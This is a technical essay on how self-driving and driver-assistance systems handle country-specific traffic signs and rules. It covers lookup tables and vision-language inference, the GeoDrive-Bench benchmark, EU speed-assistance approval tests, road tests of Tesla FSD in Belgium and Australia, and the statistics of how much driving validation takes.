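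Their model predicts the car's path over the next 2.5 seconds from the image, the car's speed, a navigation command and a code for the city. In tests on 11 cities, ten of them American, adding the city code cut the average error from 1.16 to 1.09 metres, and changes to the training objective cut it to 1.05. The full model's error fell from 0.66 to 0.60 metres at red lights but rose from 0.63 to 0.66 at stop signs. The errors are distances from the path a human driver took, so they don't show how often the model would have broken a rule.

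### Taking the country from a position or a map

In a lookup design, the car gets its location from satellite positioning or a map and loads the table of meanings for that place. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) would be a natural starting point for a developer, since it covers systems that swap the source of rules without changing the decision logic.

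In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 km of mapped roads in nine robotaxi areas in the United States and China. A language model tags each legal provision with the conditions it mentions, chosen from a list of 227. The provision applies when the current scene meets all of those conditions.

On Chinese traffic law, the model found about 95% of the correct tags, but only 76% of the tags it assigned were correct. An extra tag could stop a rule from applying where it should, and a missing tag could make it apply too widely. People would need to check such a table before a car relied on it.

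Near a border, a system can apply the wrong country's meaning even if its table is correct. Part of the border between the Netherlands and Germany runs along a street in Kerkrade and Herzogenrath, where a positioning error of a few metres could make the system place the car in the wrong country. At an ordinary crossing, the camera may detect a sign beyond the border before the car crosses. The system should therefore choose the country by the sign's location rather than the car's.

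Some rules also vary within a country, so they can't be looked up by country alone. New York City needs its own entry for turning on red, and a table of mainland China's rules would be wrong in Hong Kong, where traffic keeps to the left and signs are British-style.

Tables also go out of date. Jian and colleagues point out that legal changes take effect on specific dates, so a car has to switch to the new rules promptly. Old signs and markings may stay in use for years, so the table has to keep entries for them too.

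Li and colleagues replace the table with the local driver handbook. GPT-4 picks out one or two keywords from a description of the situation, a program finds the paragraphs containing them, and GPT-4 adapts the driving plan to those paragraphs. This filters out irrelevant rules, which can make GPT-4's answer worse. Twenty-four people judged the system's instructions in eight cases, and 70.3% thought the instructions strictly followed the local law.

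That is too low for a car to act on without further checks. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* warns that language models may invent rules or misread exceptions. It describes a safer alternative in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English and a program converts them into formal logic.

### Inferring the country from the scene

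A vision-language model can also try to work out the country from the writing on signs, the side of the road traffic drives on, or the number plates, then recall the local rule. This needs no satellite signal and no table, but the model may identify the wrong country. Britain and Singapore, for example, both drive on the left, write their signs in English, use red-bordered warning triangles and have white number plates at the front and yellow ones at the rear. Of the two, only Singapore has signs that permit a left turn on red.

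A partly correct guess about location can also lead to the wrong rule. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, InternVL3 could identify a street in Singapore only as probably in Asia and defaulted to the yellow-diamond school warning, the same mistake it made in Britain, India and China.

Some legal boundaries aren't visible. A junction just inside New York City can look the same as one just outside it, so a model can't determine from the image which rule applies. Location is therefore a better basis for choosing the rule, though the scene could still provide a useful check. If the car has loaded the rules for Japan but keeps detecting octagonal stop signs, it has probably loaded the wrong ones.

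### What GeoDrive-Bench tests

*GeoDrive-Bench*, from June 2026, measures how well models infer local rules when the prompt doesn't name the country. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions cover road scenes in six countries. Perception questions ask what the scene contains, prediction questions ask what is likely to happen, and planning questions ask what the car should do. Region questions ask about a local rule or convention that may not be visible in the image.

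The images come from six public datasets, one for each country. A detector selected frames with relevant objects, such as traffic lights and crossings. A large vision-language model, given the country and its rules, then narrowed the selection and described each scene. The team generated questions from these descriptions and the rule handbooks, with wrong options that would often be right in another country.

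The team used a model to filter out questions that general driving knowledge could answer. The model applied the other five countries' rules to each scene, and the team kept a question only if at least one of those rules changed the answer. This step and some basic quality checks reduced about 17,000 questions to 5,873. A language model then classified 11.0% of these as wrong and 4.3% as ambiguous, and people reviewed the borderline cases.

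The table shows overall accuracy in percent for seven existing models and the two DriveOPD models that the team trained. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The last two columns combine the published task scores, weighted by the number of questions, and cover only five models.

| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Right rule | Unrelated rule | Whole handbook |
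|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2 | 43.2 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.5 | 47.0 | 63.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.9 | 51.8 | 70.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 50.5 | 77.7 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.9 | 54.6 | 76.8 | – | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 57.3 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 57.4 | 77.2 | 57.0 | 77.3 |
| DriveOPD, from Qwen2.5 | 75.7 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
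| DriveOPD, from InternVL3 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 |

Asking the seven existing models to reason before answering lowered the scores of five of them. Giving them the right rule raised all seven scores by 12 to 19 points compared with asking for an answer alone.

### Results by country and task

The next table shows the accuracy of InternVL3-8B, the best existing model when given no rule. The first number in each cell is for answering directly, and the second is for answering with the right rule.

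| Country | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.3 → 73.7 | 67.2 → 71.0 | 64.7 → 83.5 | 48.6 → 63.8 |
| United States | 93.4 → 94.9 | 73.7 → 80.6 | 83.0 → 88.3 | 39.0 → 63.3 |
| United Kingdom | 84.2 → 84.6 | 64.0 → 58.4 | 73.8 → 75.9 | 33.8 → 62.4 |
| Japan | 17.6 → 95.8 | 62.9 → 86.7 | 84.5 → 81.8 | 27.1 → 50.5 |
| Singapore | 80.1 → 83.3 | 70.4 → 79.9 | 80.4 → 82.2 | 33.3 → 58.6 |
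| India | 87.3 → 86.3 | 80.1 → 75.0 | 78.8 → 72.2 | 43.3 → 68.6 |

The rule raised perception accuracy by 78 points in Japan, but changed it by less than 4 points in every other country. Most of the other models also did poorly on Japanese perception questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, scored 16.4% on them, compared with 97.0% on American ones.

The published percentages imply that about 495 of the 5,053 questions test perception in Japan. These questions account for nearly half of InternVL3-8B's overall gain from the right rule. Without them, accuracy would rise from about 66% to 75%, which is still a substantial gain but much smaller than the overall 16 points.

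Supplying the rule raised scores on region questions by 15 to 29 points in every country, which is unsurprising because the rule often states the answer. It helped less with deciding what to do, and in India it lowered both prediction and planning scores.

### When the rule is wrong

*GeoDrive-Bench* reports that, compared with step-by-step reasoning without a rule, a wrong rule lowered InternVL3-8B's score by only 0.4 points and Gemma3-12B's by 1.2, and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's by 7.3. This is the fairer baseline because the prompt that supplies a rule also includes an instruction to reason step by step. The paper also reports that existing models do much worse with a wrong rule than with the right one, with a difference of about 20 points for InternVL3-8B.

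The wrong rules were also fairly harmless, because each came from the same country's handbook but covered a different subject. A question about a red light might come with a rule about parking. A car that loaded the wrong country's table would instead have a rule about red lights that gave the wrong instruction. This would probably do more damage, but the experiment doesn't test it.

A whole handbook hurt Qwen3-VL-8B badly, but InternVL3-8B and Gemma3-12B did about as well with it as with the single relevant rule. The paper is inconsistent about whether the handbook covers several countries or only one. If it covered only the right country, the models didn't have to work out which country's rules applied, which is the hardest part of the lookup.

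### Why the models got questions wrong

The team sorted about 500 wrong answers from InternVL3-8B and its DriveOPD version into four causes: misreading the image, misidentifying the country, missing knowledge of the local rule, and faulty reasoning. Missing knowledge of the local rule accounted for 84% of the original InternVL3-8B's sampled errors in Japan, 77% in India and 69% in China.

These shares depend on how people interpreted the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. But removing the images gives some independent support. On these questions, InternVL3-8B scored higher with the right rule and no image (65.5%) than with the image and no rule (61.0%).

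The same result shows a weakness in the test. With neither an image nor a rule, the four models tested still scored 41% to 49%, well above chance. Cautious answers such as slowing down are often right whatever the scene contains. Blurring the images lowered the three stronger models' scores by only 2 to 3 points when they answered directly, which suggests that few questions depend on fine detail. A benchmark like this can't show that models would read a small or distant sign correctly.

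### Training the rules into the model

DriveOPD tries to make the handbook unnecessary. The team starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The student sees an image and a question, and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the same image and question, plus the country's handbook with every country name replaced by "this country".
3. At each word or word fragment of the student's answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two models give to the possible next ones.
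4. The program adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher never changes.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the options, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the teacher gives two options 80% and 20% and the student gives them 30% and 70%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. It is zero when the student agrees with the teacher.

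Without a rule in the prompt, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 57.9% to 75.7% and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0% to 77.3%. The standard deviation between countries fell from 11–12 points to less than 5. But InternVL3-8B's score fell by 8.5 points on perception in China and by 9.5 on prediction in Singapore.

The main problem is that the team trained DriveOPD on all 5,053 test questions. The training didn't use the answer key, but the teacher model had the handbooks the questions were based on and could answer most of them correctly. The gains therefore show that a model can learn the rules for questions it has practised, but not that it can apply them to new scenes. The team could have tested this by keeping some questions, or a whole dataset, out of training.

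The doubt is greater because each country has only one dataset, so the student could learn to recognise a country by that dataset's cameras. This shortcut could fail in a car with a different camera.

Storing the rules in the model's weights also gives up the main advantage of a separate table, which a developer can correct without retraining.

### How much the answer key can be trusted

In the main review, people checked only a tenth of the questions, plus borderline cases. A language model judged the rest. It agreed with experts on 91% of the sample, so some wrong answers probably remain. The handbooks, which draw partly on Wikipedia, also contradict each other on whether drivers in India may turn left on red. One passage says they generally may unless a sign forbids it, while another says they must wait unless a sign or green arrow permits it.

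Choosing the right option also doesn't show that a car would act on it. The questions don't test whether a system would find the stop line, notice a "no turn on red" sign in time or wait for a pedestrian. Some questions cover number plates and other subjects besides signs, markings and signals, so the overall score only roughly measures how well a model understands traffic control devices.

### Is this a perception shift?

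A system can recognise the red light and the white diamond perfectly and still need the location to determine what they mean. More photographs won't supply the location. "Perception shift" is therefore a poor description of these cases, because it suggests that the model can't see foreign devices properly and needs more foreign images.

But the "missing rule" category in *GeoDrive-Bench* also includes cases that are closer to perception. *GeoDrive-Bench* reports that models often detect Japan's triangular stop sign but don't connect it to the instruction to stop. This is an appearance shift, and training on Japanese signs or describing the sign in the prompt could fix it.

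A developer can separate these errors by asking the model to describe the device, then name it, then say what the device requires at a given location. A wrong description suggests that the model misperceived the device. If the description is right but the name is wrong, the model may not know the design. If only the final answer is wrong, the developer should check the location and the rule before collecting more images.

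## Deciding whether a system is ready for another country's roads

A dataset test scores predictions on preselected images, while a road test can score the whole process, from capturing the image to applying the local rule. For example, a road test can check whether the car displays the right speed limit just after it passes a sign.

### How the EU tests speed-limit recognition

New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which displays the current limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to slow the car. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the tests, which start from a catalogue of the speed-limit signs in each member state. The catalogue gives the limit the system should adopt for each sign, with separate values for cars, buses, vans and lorries.

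Many of these signs show no number. The sign for the start of a motorway means a speed limit for cars of 120 km/h in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria, so the catalogue is in effect a national table of rules. It also has to include old designs. The Czech list has two versions of the motorway sign, one of them valid only until the end of 2025.

A new car's system has to pass three tests:

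1. Testers put out at least three numbered speed limit signs that are not in the car's map. The car must display the right limit within 2 seconds of passing each one.
2. The car passes at least three signs that imply a limit without stating it, such as a motorway sign or the end of a limit. The deadline is the same.
3. The car drives 400 km on public roads, with at least 25% of the distance on urban roads, 25% on other ordinary roads and 25% on motorways or similar roads. At least 15% must be in the dark. The system must have the right limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road.

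The first test is the most useful check on perception because a car that only looked up speed limits on a map would fail it, unless other vehicles had reported the new signs.

### What the pass marks let through

The whole 400 km drive can be in one country. The manufacturer has to identify difficult situations in other EU member states and document how the system handles them, and the testers judge whether those steps were adequate. A car could therefore pass after a drive in Spain and go on sale in Finland without any tester having driven it there.

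The test can even score a wrong speed limit as correct. The limit outside towns is normally 70 km/h in Flanders and 90 in Wallonia. For the Belgian sign that ends a built-up area, the catalogue lists 90 but allows the system to use 70 if it can tell which region it is in. A car that displays 90 after this sign in Flanders matches the catalogue, so the test scores it as correct.

Testers also leave out signs that are hidden, twisted or ambiguous, signs with extra conditions such as a time of day, and signs whose rule changed in the previous 12 months. But the manufacturer can ask them to count the distance where the system got such a sign right, so these signs can raise the score but not lower it.

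The country setting is another weak point. The system may detect the country automatically or leave the driver to select it. A driver who crosses from France into Belgium and forgets to change the setting could see a motorway limit of 130 km/h instead of 120.

These allowances make more sense for a system that only assists. The European Commission explains in its recitals that ISA should not have to interpret limits better than an average driver, or have the abilities of a self-driving car. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a car could safely control its own speed in 27 countries.

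### Road tests in Britain

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles (7,200 km) in 2026. It scored them by distance, as the EU does, and also by whether they showed the new limit each time it changed. The table shows the percentages reported in Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
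|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4 | 90.3 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98 | 82.6 |
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 |

All three cars would pass the EU's 90% mark for distance, but the MG got about one in four speed limit changes wrong. Suppose a 100 km route has 20 changes of limit, and a car misses five of them but shows the right limit 1 km later each time. It scores 95% by distance and 75% by changes. Adding a long motorway stretch with one limit would raise the distance score but barely affect the score by changes.

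Scoring by changes is more useful to a developer, because each change is a new sign to read, but it still counts small and large errors the same. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph out, while the BMW's errors were much larger.

All the cars also displayed limits that Britain doesn't use, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham recommends filtering out such values for each market, according to *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026). This is easy with a table of each country's limits, but the filter can't catch a plausible mistake, such as showing 40 where the limit is 30.

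The results don't show that British roads caused the errors. Thatcham blamed the Tesla's errors on poor map data in the countryside and on LED signs, both of which could cause trouble in any country. To isolate the effect of the country, testers would have to try the same car and software in several countries.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, used an earlier check that covered about 60 miles of mixed roads. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the new check will cover about 1,200 miles (1,900 km) in at least three European countries.

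### What other approval rules ask for

Few approval rules go into as much detail about local traffic-control devices. The UN's lane departure regulation lists lane markings by country, but a manufacturer can pass using only one country's markings. For systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision, the EU relies on UN Regulation No 171, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1122* (2025) added to its approval rules.

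In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. UN Regulation No 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel technical regulation suits countries with other systems, including the United States. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

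Under the new rules, the manufacturer must describe where the system is meant to operate, including its geographic limits and the characteristics of the roads (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It must also use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system obeys traffic rules (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

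This lets regulators ask for much stronger evidence than a 400 km drive. But the evidence they get depends heavily on how closely they question the manufacturer, since a safety case could treat the whole EU as one operating area and barely cover Ireland's diamond-shaped warning signs or Austria's flashing green lights. Regulators could ask the manufacturer to compare local signs, markings and signals with those in the training data, and to provide results for each one that differs.

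China has a more detailed method for testing whether automated cars follow the traffic rules of the country where they operate. It includes 12 driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, according to a summary of China's presentation to the UN (UNECE, 2025). The tests combine simulation, closed sites and real roads.

### Tesla in the Netherlands and Belgium

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing on its track and on public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 test runs by the authority, along with data from Teslas driven in Europe with and without the system.

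Belgium used the Dutch data and added a shorter test of the differences in roads and rules, according to Belga's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads*. The test covered 5,000 km. Its targets included trams, cycle streets, the detection of built-up areas, supplementary signs and temporary signals at roadworks, according to EVwire. This design is sensible because it concentrates on what changes at the border instead of repeating the whole approval.

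After the Flemish government approved FSD, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 km with it over three days in July 2026. The system exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, where it averaged 44 km/h. It displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones (Landymore, 2026, *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*). It also did not display the right limit in any of six cycle streets, although these were among the targets of the official test.

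Tesla's supervised self-driving system often read speed limit signs correctly but then displayed the wrong limit. Its screen showed the 30 km/h sign by the road, then a limit of 50, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). A test on cropped sign images would have counted these cases as successes. The system could have used an outdated map, or it could have treated the zone sign, which applies to every street until the zone ends, as an ordinary limit that ends at the next junction.

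Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and its test was small. The speeding is also harder to interpret than the wrong display, because FSD can exceed a limit it has read correctly. New Mobility News' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026) reports that Swedish officials were surprised to learn that Tesla permits this. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), another campaign group, argues that the speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules.

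The Flemish transport ministry responded that FSD is a learning system and that the driver remains fully responsible. RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. EU governments may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Tesla in Australia

Australian signs combine US-style yellow warning diamonds with speed limits in a red ring. A researcher's account of 100 days with FSD there (University of Queensland, 2026) describes trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools. The driver had to intervene more than 90% of the time. In one case, the car obeyed a school limit in the evening, long after the school had closed.

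When a speed limit applies only at certain hours on school days, reading the number is easier than working out whether the limit is in force. The system has to read the hours and know whether it is a school day. The EU's speed-assistance test would probably not show whether a system can do this, because it doesn't require systems to handle limits that depend on the time.

The car also weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. The account gives this as an example of markings and layouts that are easy for people but hard for the system. There are no matching figures for American school zones or bridges, so the account can't show how much of the trouble came from Australia's conventions.

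### How much driving it takes

Suppose a system misses a share p of its encounters with a certain sign. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If a car meets the sign once every 500 km, that takes 1.5 million km of driving. At 400 km a day, this would take one car more than ten years, or 20 cars about six months.

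Even a good system could fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. After one miss, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the developer needs 4,700 encounters in total, or almost 2.4 million km.

Official road tests are far too short for this. A 400 km drive has a 45% chance of not including such a sign. Belgium's 5,000 km test would include about ten, and even if the system missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be 26%. Euro NCAP (2025) accepts in its truck protocol that its speed-assistance test can't provide statistically significant evidence for the whole of Europe. The test is meant to check the manufacturer's own evidence.

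A short test can still reveal a serious problem. If the six Belgian cycle streets were independent encounters, six failures would put the 95% upper bound on the system's success rate at 39%. Six successes would have provided almost no evidence that the system was ready.

### Why frames don't count as encounters

A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 90 images of a sign that is in view for 3 seconds. Like GTSRB's 30 photographs of each sign, these images aren't independent. A developer who counted 3,000 correct frames might have tested only 33 signs, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 9% instead of 0.1%.

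Driving past the same sign on different days is better, because the light and traffic change, but the sign itself doesn't. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent encounters as:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of passes per sign, and r measures how similar the results are across passes of the same sign, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a car passes 100 signs 30 times each and r is 0.5, the 3,000 passes count as about 194 independent ones. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.5%.

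Software updates cause a similar problem. The developer can count an old version's encounters towards a new version only after checking that the new version would have handled them the same way.

### What can replace road driving

On a test track, a developer can set up a rare sign whenever it is needed and measure whether the car stops in time. Three thousand passes might take weeks instead of years. But track signs tend to be clean, upright and few, so the passes are far from independent. The tests also include only the signs, markings and signals that the developer knew about.

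Replayed video is probably the best way to cover the distance. Local cars can record millions of kilometres, and the developer can run each new software version on the same recordings. To find the signs the system missed, the developer needs an independent record of which signs were there. If the system's own detector determines which clips are saved, the signs it fails to detect will never enter the test. Replay also can't show what happens after a mistake, because the recorded car doesn't respond to the new software's decisions.

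Simulation can show that, and it can vary the light, rain and traffic around one sign thousands of times. Its weakness is limited realism, as with synthetic training images. The EU's speed-assistance rules accept laboratory versions of several tests if the manufacturer has shown that they are equivalent. A developer should meet the same condition by comparing simulated and real results for signs common enough to test both ways.

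These methods reduce the distance needed for known signs, but some local driving remains necessary to find devices that nobody put on the list.

### A checklist ordered by harm

The order below reflects the probable harm of missing a sign or signal once. A car that runs a red light enters the path of drivers who have a green light and don't expect it. At a stop sign, cross traffic may be just as fast but is usually lighter. A missed no-entry sign can lead to a head-on crash, though on a slow one-way street both drivers often have time to stop. They may not have time on a motorway slip road, so no-entry signs there belong at the top with red lights.

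| Device | What to check locally | Fallback | What the fallback fails to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Near-side lights at the stop line, lights at the next junction, local phases and arrows | A map of signal positions, with a stop if the expected light isn't visible | Temporary lights at roadworks and newly built junctions |
| Stop | Local shapes and words, worn stop lines, partly hidden signs | A map of stop signs, or slowing at every junction with unclear priority | New signs; slowing down also doesn't meet the duty to stop |
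| No entry | Slip roads, exemptions on plates, signs visible only after turning | One-way directions in the map | Temporary closures and streets whose direction has changed |
| Speed limit | Units, zones, limits without numbers, times of day, LED signs | The lower of the map's limit and the camera's | Cases where both are too high; a false low reading can cause sharp braking |

Speed limits come last because missing one is less likely to cause a crash, but the harm can add up. Cars pass many more speed-limit signs than no-entry signs, and a car at 50 km/h has 2.8 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h. A system that reads limits as badly as the cars in Thatcham's test would get some wrong every day.

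The harm a miss could cause should also determine the acceptable miss rate. If a car meets 20 red lights a day and misses 0.1% of them, it runs one about every 50 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars runs 20 a day. A driverless service would need a far lower rate. Showing by driving alone that a system misses no more than one red light in a million would take 3 million red lights without a miss.

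Independent fallbacks can make up part of the difference. If the camera misses 0.1% of red lights and the map check fails 1% of the time, the car runs one red light in 100,000, provided the two fail independently. At roadworks they may fail together, because the camera misses an unfamiliar temporary light where the map is also out of date.

If the car is restricted to fixed routes, the developer can check all of them instead of estimating from a sample. In a service area with 300 approaches with traffic lights, for example, the developer can inspect every approach and drive it repeatedly, by day and night. But the area can change overnight. A closed road may also force the car onto a street that nobody has checked, so the car needs a safe place to stop as well as a route.

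Another fallback is a supervising driver, which the Dutch and Belgian approvals of FSD rely on. Drivers can notice a red light that the car fails to respond to, but they are less likely to notice a wrong speed limit, especially if they are visiting the country and the screen shows the same wrong limit.

For the same reason, driver interventions are an incomplete record of errors after launch, so the developer should also log every disagreement between camera and map, and have people review a random sample of drives with no intervention. The checks have to continue as signs change. The EU requires manufacturers to keep speed-limit recognition reliable for 14 years after a car is built, with map updates at least once a year.
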